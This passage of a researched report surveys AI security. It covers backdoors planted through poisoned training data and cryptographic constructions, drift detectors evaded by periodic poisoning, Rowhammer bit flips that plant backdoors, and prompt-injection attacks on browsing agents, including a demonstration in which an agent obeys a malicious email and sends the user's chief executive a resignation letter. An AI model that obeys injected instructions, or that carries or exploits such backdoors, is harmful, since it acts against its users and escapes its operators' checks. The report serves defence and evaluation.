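where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the poisoned lists both are always 1, so the data determine only the sum a + b. Training favours simple solutions, which here means putting most of the weight on a, the task. If Michael then asks for a story, there is no number task, and with b close to zero the reply is in English. The clean lists are number tasks without Michael and without any influence of German, so they push a towards zero. To keep fitting the poisoned lists, b has to rise, and the name becomes a trigger.

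The researchers saw the same effect in other settings. The table shows how often the implanted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Behaviour | Poisoned data without the added clean data | With the added clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
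| Misreading handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row shows the smallest increase but is the most worrying because the behaviour is harmful. The 6.7% is about the same as for the untrained model, so a developer who tested the cheating examples in isolation would have concluded that they did no broader harm. In the digit experiment, the classifier almost never made the error unless the trigger, a white patch in the corner, was present, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the error.

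These experiments used small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data in task and format. Unrelated clean data did not produce it. One model also learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone when trained on 100,000 of them. The results still undermine the practice of approving each dataset separately. A developer has to test the model trained on the final mixture, and an unknown trigger is as hard to find in that model as in any other.

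### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape any practical detector, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm could keep a secret key that shows how to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

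One of their proofs applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It covers the case where the bank can query the model but not look inside it. Even if the bank had the original model, finding a single input on which the two differ would be as hard as forging a signature. The backdoored model is therefore as accurate as the original on any test the bank could run.

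A stronger proof covers the case where the bank can inspect all the weights and the training data. The firm uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. The bank could not tell the resulting model from one trained honestly without solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. This proof applies only to certain simple kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer. But the signature proof already rules out assurance from queries alone when the bank doesn't trust the trainer, so the warning is serious even if the stronger proof doesn't extend to large language models.

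Both proofs assume that the attacker does the training. Someone who can only slip documents into another company's data has less power, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves. Call the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers V. If the attacker plants V through labelled examples alone, the training process must have learned V from those examples. A defender with the same number of examples can therefore run the same process and learn V too. If the planted backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and goes off by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule will be wrong on at most

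max(ε₀, ε₁)

of all inputs. It follows that a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. With an easy secret rule, both the attacker and the defender succeeded, and with a hard one, both did no better than chance.

The defender in this proof has the model's weights, knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used. A bank that has never seen the trigger has no such examples. Kaneko suggests they could come from red-teaming or investigating an incident, so the result may help more after an attack than before one. The result also doesn't apply if the attacker can edit the weights or choose the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues.

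Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the firm used them, but such proofs require far more computing than the training. The customer could also add random noise to each input before giving it to the model, which would disrupt the tiny alterations that set off the backdoor. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the alterations are, and too much noise would make the model useless for honest applicants. Training the model a little further is less promising, because the backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

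## Telling ordinary drift from an attack

A backdoor gives no sign until someone uses it. Most other problems in a deployed model appear as changes in its inputs or results, and the operator has to work out whether someone caused them on purpose. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for this. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, wrote the guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Australia and New Zealand.

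The guidance covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. An organisation that trains on other people's data, or builds on their models, inherits any errors or poisoning in them. Maliciously modified data means deliberate poisoning, although the agencies also discuss accidents such as duplicate records under this heading. They consider data drift natural and expected.

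### Poisoning web data for $60

The agencies took their figures on supply-chain attacks from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which describes two cheap attacks. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of those domains can change what later users download without changing the list.

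In 2023, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. For $1,000, the buyer could have controlled at least 0.1% of COYO-700M. In a simulated attack on LAION-400M, just 1,000 poisoned images made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month for developers and others to use. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the software copies a page stays in the published version for good. The software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. The share of malicious edits that end up in the copy is the average, over all articles, of

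P(nobody reverts the edit before the copy) × (1 if the edit comes before the copy, 0 if not).

Editing earlier lowers the first factor, and editing later lowers the second. With the best timing, the share is 6.5%.

The agencies state that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues say this holds "absent any other defensive measures", and they expect limits on rapid editing and bans on IP addresses to keep a real attacker below that figure. They also looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none.

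A model trained on poisoned data is faulty from its first day in use. Monitoring for drift would not reveal the fault, because nothing changes after deployment.

### Gradual or abrupt

The agencies say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to be an attack. They reason that attackers often want a large effect quickly. This rule can be tested on the four combinations of speed (gradual or abrupt) and cause (drift or attack).

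| | Innocent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | A clinic's patients grow older | An attacker adds a little poison to each month's retraining data |
| Abrupt | A pandemic, or a software fault | An intruder replaces the model file |

The rule classifies the older patients and the replaced file correctly, but it fails on abrupt changes that are not attacks, which are common. COVID-19 changed the chest X-rays in Ontario within weeks, and a routine change at Anthropic sharply increased the share of misrouted requests within days. Two of the agencies' own examples of drift can also happen overnight. In one, a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres. In the other, a merger changes who looks at which files, and a security system mistakes the new pattern for a threat.

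Gradual change can be hostile too. The agencies' remaining example of drift is a new type of malware that an anti-virus program doesn't recognise. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, attributes drift in that field to both benign and malicious changes, but mainly to the constantly changing behaviour of malware. Malware authors therefore cause most of this drift, even if none of them has touched the model.

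A patient attacker can also hide a change from the monitoring. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show how in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. Most drift detectors compare the data in two windows of time, such as this week and last week. Let f(t) be the share of records at time t that come from the attacker. If the windows are next to each other and both have length l, the detector finds nothing whenever

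f(t + l) = f(t) for all t.

For example, if bad records arrive every Monday, each one-week window contains one Monday's worth. The two windows therefore have the same mix of good and bad records, and even a perfect statistical test would detect no difference between them.

The researchers tried this on streams of 1,000 data points that switched back and forth between two distributions, using maximum mean discrepancy and windows of 100 points. In most of the 500 runs, the smallest p-value in the whole stream was between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to raise an alarm. A detector that compared each window with a fixed set of 150 early points caught the same drift every time or almost every time. Running two detectors with different windows therefore makes the drift much harder to hide. The trick also works only if the pattern is present from the start, because otherwise the first bad Monday would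 fall in one window and not the other.

Operators can make a drift detector ignore harmless cycles by comparing windows of data that each cover a full cycle. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. With one-day windows the detector flagged weekends, but with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak.

Attackers may also target drift detectors. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors. A team that has tested only its classifier against attacks therefore can't assume that its detector will withstand them.

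The rule's usefulness depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one change in 100 is an attack, and that 80% of attacks but only 30% of innocent changes are abrupt. Out of 10,000 changes, 80 are abrupt attacks and 2,970 are abrupt but innocent. An abrupt change then has a 2.6% chance of being an attack, compared with 0.3% for a gradual one, so abrupt changes are more suspicious but most are still innocent. With these invented rates, attacks would have to make up more than 27% of all changes for an abrupt change to be more likely an attack than not.

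Experiments on networks of connected devices support the same conclusion. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned a classifier's data and ran a drift detector on its predictions. Some alarms coincided with the poisoning, but they were a very small share of all alarms.

The rule still helps staff decide what to look at first. An abrupt change can do a lot of harm before anyone reacts. It also has a starting date, so staff can look up what else happened that day, which they can't do for a change that developed gradually over a year.

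### Evidence that separates the causes

It is hard to infer the cause of a change from its shape, because different causes can produce identical data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much each person listens. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, and those users are no more likely to leave than before.

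The researchers simulated both and, without new labels, estimated the model's new F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The table shows the average error of three estimates.

| What really changed | Assuming no change in the score | Assuming users changed | Assuming records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
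| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An analyst who guessed the wrong cause did worse than one who assumed the score hadn't changed. Neither cause was hostile, but an intruder who corrupted the listening records would produce the same data as the failed match. To tell such an attack from a failed match, the analyst needs evidence from outside the data.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different code, so an operator who recorded the hash when accepting a model can later check that the file hasn't changed. The recorded hash has to be stored where an intruder can't edit it. A digital signature on the hash also shows who vouched for the file.

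A hash mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, although a match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file. Carlini and colleagues had the original images from a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures collected in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The researchers searched this dataset for domains that had changed both images and owners, and found only one genuine case, a speculator showing advertisements. Discarding every mismatch protects a developer from the expired-domain attack but loses most of the data, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures.

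Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations keep the history in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes. Distinguishing an attack from an innocent change requires a log of who made the change and under what authority. For example, a changed unit of measurement is a mistake or a poorly announced improvement if an engineer made the change at a manager's request, but an attack if someone made it from a stolen account.

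The operator should also keep a frozen copy of the accepted model and its settings on a separate machine. Running the frozen and live versions on the same recent inputs narrows down the possible causes of a change in behaviour.

| Frozen and live versions | Results on recent inputs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Any | Model file, settings, server or memory |
| Agree | Differ from earlier results | Users, data pipeline or manipulated inputs |
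| Agree | Look the same but are now often wrong | Concept drift or faulty labels |

If a language model's answers vary, the operator has to compare many of them statistically. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the operator froze the copy, because both versions have it.

### A correct file and a corrupted model

Even when the model file on disk has the right hash, the copy in use may differ from it. To run a model, the computer copies its weights into memory, which stores each bit as an electric charge. Reading some rows of memory rapidly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets one program alter another's data without permission to write to it.

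In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the effect on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) often used to run AI models. They cut the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71% to about 0.1% by flipping a single bit. The damage depended on which bit they flipped. Each weight was a 16-bit number with an exponent, which sets its scale, and a fraction, which sets its exact value. Turning the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Flips in the fraction changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

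The attack required the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction turned off. It flipped no bits on two other NVIDIA GPU models. Error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, would have stopped the attack but slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%.

A backdoor is harder to detect than a failure that makes the model useless, which any monitoring would catch. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit. On average, it worked 99.6% of the time when the trigger was present and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.06%. The frozen and live versions would agree on nearly every normal input, and the file's hash would still match.

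Attackers can't count on such results in practice. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), attacks of this kind don't account for the other bits that flip at the same time, and their reported success often comes from one favourable device and doesn't carry over to other memory chips. But error correction, which NVIDIA recommends as the main defence, has also become less reliable. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past it on an A6000 by causing far more flips than earlier attacks. When two bits flip close together, the hardware can detect the error but not repair it, and when three do, it may miss the error.

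These attacks leave traces. NVIDIA's software counts the errors it corrects, and an error it can't correct shuts the GPU down until someone resets it. These shutdowns happened about once an hour during the 2026 attack. Operators can also periodically hash the weights in memory, which shouldn't change while the model is in use. If the hash doesn't match but the file on disk is correct, that would suggest a problem in the memory or the loading software.

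### Signing and attestation in 2026

Signing models has become technically easy. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a free system that links signatures to the signer's login identity and records them in a public log. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) helped create a standard for signing AI models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used that standard since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

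Many people, however, run a quantised copy of the file the developer signed, compressed by someone else to fit on an ordinary computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. None recorded the software and processor settings that an outsider would need to reproduce the file from the original.

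Without those settings, a user who repeats the compression may get a different file even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers differently. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The rounding differences can also hide an attack. Scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass for rounding, and the statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. One compiler setting would remove the differences on the machines tested, with almost no loss of quality.

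Publishers often sign only the weights, which leaves another gap. A model also comes with templates that format its input, and an attacker who alters a template can change the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that signing and checking the whole package prevents the attack it describes, but that open model-sharing sites rarely do this.

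Attestation extends the checks from files to the machine that runs them. The processor signs a report on its own state, using a key built into the hardware, and the customer compares the report with the expected values. For a GPU, the report covers the hardware's identity, firmware, driver and memory isolation settings, according to the security company Fortanix. An organisation can encrypt its model and have a server release the decryption key only to machines that pass this check.

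Organisations can buy attestation products. Intel (2026) offers a joint check of a protected virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPU, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support in the company's three latest generations of data-centre hardware. These offerings are much weaker evidence that organisations use attestation than that they can buy it. For hosted language models, *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that combines attestation with tamper-proof software logs. If providers adopted something similar, customers could check what was running instead of inferring it from the model's answers.

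A report made at start-up doesn't cover a bit that flips an hour later. The protected mode also helps by reserving the whole GPU for one customer. Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that this prevents the sharing their attack needed, though they had not tested other attacks on such machines.

### The order of an investigation

The agencies prescribe one response in detail, which is to stop training and audit the whole training database if it fails its certificate check. For a model already in use, it makes sense to first save the evidence that will disappear soonest, then run the checks that rule out the most causes. Suppose a bank's fraud model normally flags 2% of transfers, but one Tuesday starts flagging only 1%.

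1. **Limit the harm and save the evidence.** The bank sends large transfers to human reviewers. It saves recent inputs, outputs and logs, and a copy of the weights in memory, before anyone restarts the system. A restart reloads the weights from disk and would erase any flipped bits.
2. **Check the files.** Staff compare the hashes of the weights, settings and supporting code with those recorded when the bank accepted the model. They also compare the saved weights with a fresh copy loaded from the verified file. Suppose everything matches.
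3. **Run the frozen copy on Tuesday's transfers.** It also flags 1%, so the live model has not changed and the cause is probably in the inputs.
4. **Trace the inputs.** The amounts are a hundred times smaller than on Monday. Provenance records lead to a conversion step that now sends pounds where the model expects pence. Staff correct the amounts and run the frozen copy again. If it flags 2%, the units explain the whole drop. If it flags only 1.4%, something else has changed too.
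5. **Find out who made the change.** An approved request from the payments team suggests an accident. An unfamiliar account and a run of large transfers to new recipients suggest an attack.
6. **Find what the bad data reached.** The bank rechecks every transfer since Tuesday. If it has retrained any model on data from that period, it goes back to the previous version.

If the inputs are genuine, the bank needs investigators to label a random sample of recent transfers to find out whether fraud has become less common or criminals have learned to make their transfers look ordinary. If step 2 reveals an unexplained mismatch, the bank should immediately replace the file with a verified copy and investigate afterwards. Most mismatches are probably mistakes, but leaving an intruder's version in control of payments would do far more harm than reinstalling the model.

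## Repeated red-teaming of web-browsing agents

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack does not change the model, so the hash of the model file still matches, and a frozen copy would probably make the same mistake on the same page. Unlike poisoning training data, prompt injection requires no access to the model before release.

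OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked a browsing agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found a malicious email in the inbox, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains why agents can be hijacked. CAISI, the part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute, did this work in January 2025. Agents built on language models generally combine the developer's instructions with whatever they read into a single input, with no clear separation between instructions and information. A browsing agent also reads text that almost anyone could have written, including emails, shared documents and forum posts. Because it can act through its user's accounts, an injection may make it send money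 or delete files, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

### New attacks on an unchanged model

CAISI tested agents that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting such attacks. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks from ETH Zurich that covers office work, travel, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters text containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

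The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests an attacker needs little knowledge of the agent's environment.

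Both tests used the same model, so the 11% reflected the age of the attacks as much as the model's strength. A fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and that bound rises when someone thinks of a better attack. The results of a pre-release test therefore go out of date even if the developer never changes the model.

CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates for individual tasks differed widely. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was both easy and dangerous, since the script could enable further attacks, but the average gives this task the same weight as the harmless email.

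### From one attempt to many

Because a language model's answers vary, an attack that fails once may work later. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds has the same form as the chance of hitting a rare backdoor trigger in a random test:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, this is 22% for 25 attempts and 63% for 100. An attacker who can send emails at almost no cost can easily make that many attempts.

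When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula would have given almost exactly 100%, but it fails here because some attacks are more likely to succeed than others. If four attacks eventually succeed and one never does, the average can't exceed 80%, however many times they are repeated.

The 1% example has the same problem. A 1% average could mean that an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding per attempt in every scenario, which rises to 22% over 25 attempts. It could also mean that the attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others, so the average stays at 1% however many attempts are made. The formula gives the highest result consistent with a given average. A developer who knows only the average can't tell whether to limit the number of attempts or to find and fix one bad scenario.

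Anthropic published results of repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate without safeguards would have reached 99% by the 25th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

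Buyers therefore need to know whether a published attack success rate covers one attempt or many. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser extension and describes it as a meaningful risk. But Anthropic measured the extension's robustness with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques. The 1% is probably the rate after many attempts, so it would be wrong to compound it over repeated attempts to get 22%.

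### Defences that passed their own tests

Researchers have proposed many defences against prompt injection, and most reported that attacks almost never got through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Some of the 12 were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden material out of the model.

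The attacks came from computer programs and from more than 500 people in an online competition. The programs proposed attacks, scored the results and improved the attacks over many rounds. The table shows the results of these automated attacks on four defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95% |
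| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's standard attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against Spotlighting, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% against their own defense. A buyer could not have learned from those figures how the two defenses would perform against a determined attacker.

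On a selection of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while one of the automated methods succeeded 69% of the time. This shows that an automated test can miss weaknesses that people find. Because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and, for some detectors, access to the detector's confidence scores. Their attack success rates therefore show whether someone can break a defence, but don't measure how often criminals will. The researchers still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

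### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that gives a better idea of how hard it is to attack current models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks with a prize fund of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

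In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through a job, such as sorting email or fixing a program, and the participant wrote one piece of the text the agent would read next. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which was a sensible precaution because the paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested.

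Every model failed at least once. The table compares the models with the lowest and highest success rates and excludes four scenarios from a preliminary round.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts per success | 200 | 12 |
| Scenarios in which some attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

Opus 4.5 was 17 times as resistant as Gemini 2.5 Pro when measured by attempts, but less than three times as resistant when measured by scenarios, because persistent attackers eventually succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The measure by attempts is more relevant to a defender who can block an attacker after a few failures. Otherwise, the measure by scenarios is more relevant.

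The success rates also exclude attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also passed the check. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. An operator worried about stolen files should use these higher figures, since the files are still stolen when the agent's reply reveals the theft.

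Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and an expert with more time or more money at stake could succeed more often. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The results are therefore useful for comparing how hard models are to attack, but they don't reliably show how often attacks on agents succeed in daily use.

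After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A developer therefore can't judge a strong model's security with attacks collected from weak ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same pattern and concludes that security tests have to keep changing.

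Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies sell them. This contest would come closer to real use, because a finished product has safeguards that a bare model lacks.

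### How OpenAI hardens its browser

Competitions take weeks to organise, and OpenAI has automated part of the work for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The agent sees web pages and can click and type as its user would. In December 2025 OpenAI explained how it looks for attacks and repairs the weaknesses they reveal:

1. A language model that OpenAI has trained as an attacker proposes an injection.
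2. A simulator shows how the browsing agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards it for success, so it improves with practice.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the attacks that worked. Engineers also use the records to improve the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards.
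5. The attacker goes to work on the new version.

If OpenAI sees criminals using a new method, it can add that method to the same process. The automated attacker has an advantage over criminals because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, including some of a kind that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had identified. One new class of attacks prompted an update, which OpenAI had sent to all Atlas users by the time it published the account.

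OpenAI describes the results as "early promise" but doesn't report how many attacks the program found, how often they worked before and after the update, how long the repairs took or how often users encounter real attacks. An outsider can't tell whether the update cut the attacks' success rate from 50% to 40% or from 5% to almost nothing.

Even a large drop in the attack success rate would be weak evidence if OpenAI measured it with the attacks it had used for training. MetaSecAlign also learned from known attacks, and adaptive attackers still beat it 96% of the time. OpenAI could measure progress better by training a new attacker against each version of the agent, with the same compute limit, and publishing how much compute the attacker used before its first success. If that amount rose from version to version, the agent would be getting harder to attack, at least for attackers trained this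 way.

An attacker and an agent from the same company may also share blind spots, so outside testers are still necessary. In the summer of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute met OpenAI about once a week and sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to repairs. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that without such a feedback loop, red-teaming is only for show. They also want red-teamers to examine the organisation around a model, including its assumptions about how people will use it. For Atlas, red-teamers might ask why an agent that drafts out-of-office replies can send letters to the chief executive.

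### Results in 2026

Attack success rates fell during 2026, at least on the tests that developers published. In June Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. In July its Opus 5 did better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own test of browsing agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

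Zero successes is an impressive result, but like the backdoor scanner's clean record on 13 models, it can't rule out a small risk. If the true success rate were 2.3%, a test of this size would still find no successes 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a success. These figures also apply to real attacks only if the scenarios resemble what attackers will try, which nobody can know in advance.

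Google's models have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues tried their collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants had developed the attacks on other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had adapted them to Gemini 3 Pro. CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a reason to expect a higher rate once someone adapts them.

Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models. This helps them fix weaknesses, but a fair test of the next model then requires attacks its developer hasn't seen.

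### Vassilev's theorem

OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, tries to prove the stronger claim that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the result in June 2026, after a journal had published it, and presented the proof as support for constantly monitoring and updating AI systems.

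Let Π be an organisation's policy on prompts, and Γ the set of prompts that Π deems unacceptable and blocks. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev treats all guardrails, such as filters and monitoring systems, as checkers. The theorem states that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

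The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the length of computer programs:

1. Γ is infinite. If it had a longest prompt, adding a harmless sentence to that prompt would give a longer one that also belongs to Γ.
2. Choose a number n, and let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
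3. Write a program that searches through all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. The number n appears only once in this program and takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a million and the rest of the program has 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that only programs of more than a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. T is true for infinitely many prompts, but the checker can't verify it for any of them.

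The argument establishes a limit on what a checker can prove about the length of programs, but not that a harmful prompt gets through. Γ contains only prompts that the policy already blocks, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The conclusion is also false as stated, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite and lets no attack through. Such a guardrail would be useless, so a correct theorem would have to require that the system still answers legitimate requests, which Vassilev's theorem does not.

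Real models accept only prompts of limited length, and Vassilev offers a second theorem for them. The checker's size is a problem here because the search program has to contain the checker. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters each, has some 32 million bits, while a detector with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 billion. The contradiction requires n to exceed the length of the search program, and so 1.6 billion. But a program that spells out a prompt is only slightly longer than the prompt, so T is then false for every prompt the model accepts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because no checker accepts a proof of a false statement, but this does not limit the guardrail.

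*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related result with fewer gaps. An AI system writes programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide which ones may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but no set of checkable rules can certify all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. Otherwise, the gatekeeper could use those rules to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

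This gatekeeper can still be completely safe if it also rejects some harmless programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty rarely arose, although it always did with programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle stresses that the theorems give no probability of harm. They concern programs rather than web pages, but they illustrate a sound impossibility result, which identifies the trade-off between safety and usefulness instead of ruling out safety.

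### Does the theorem support constant updating?

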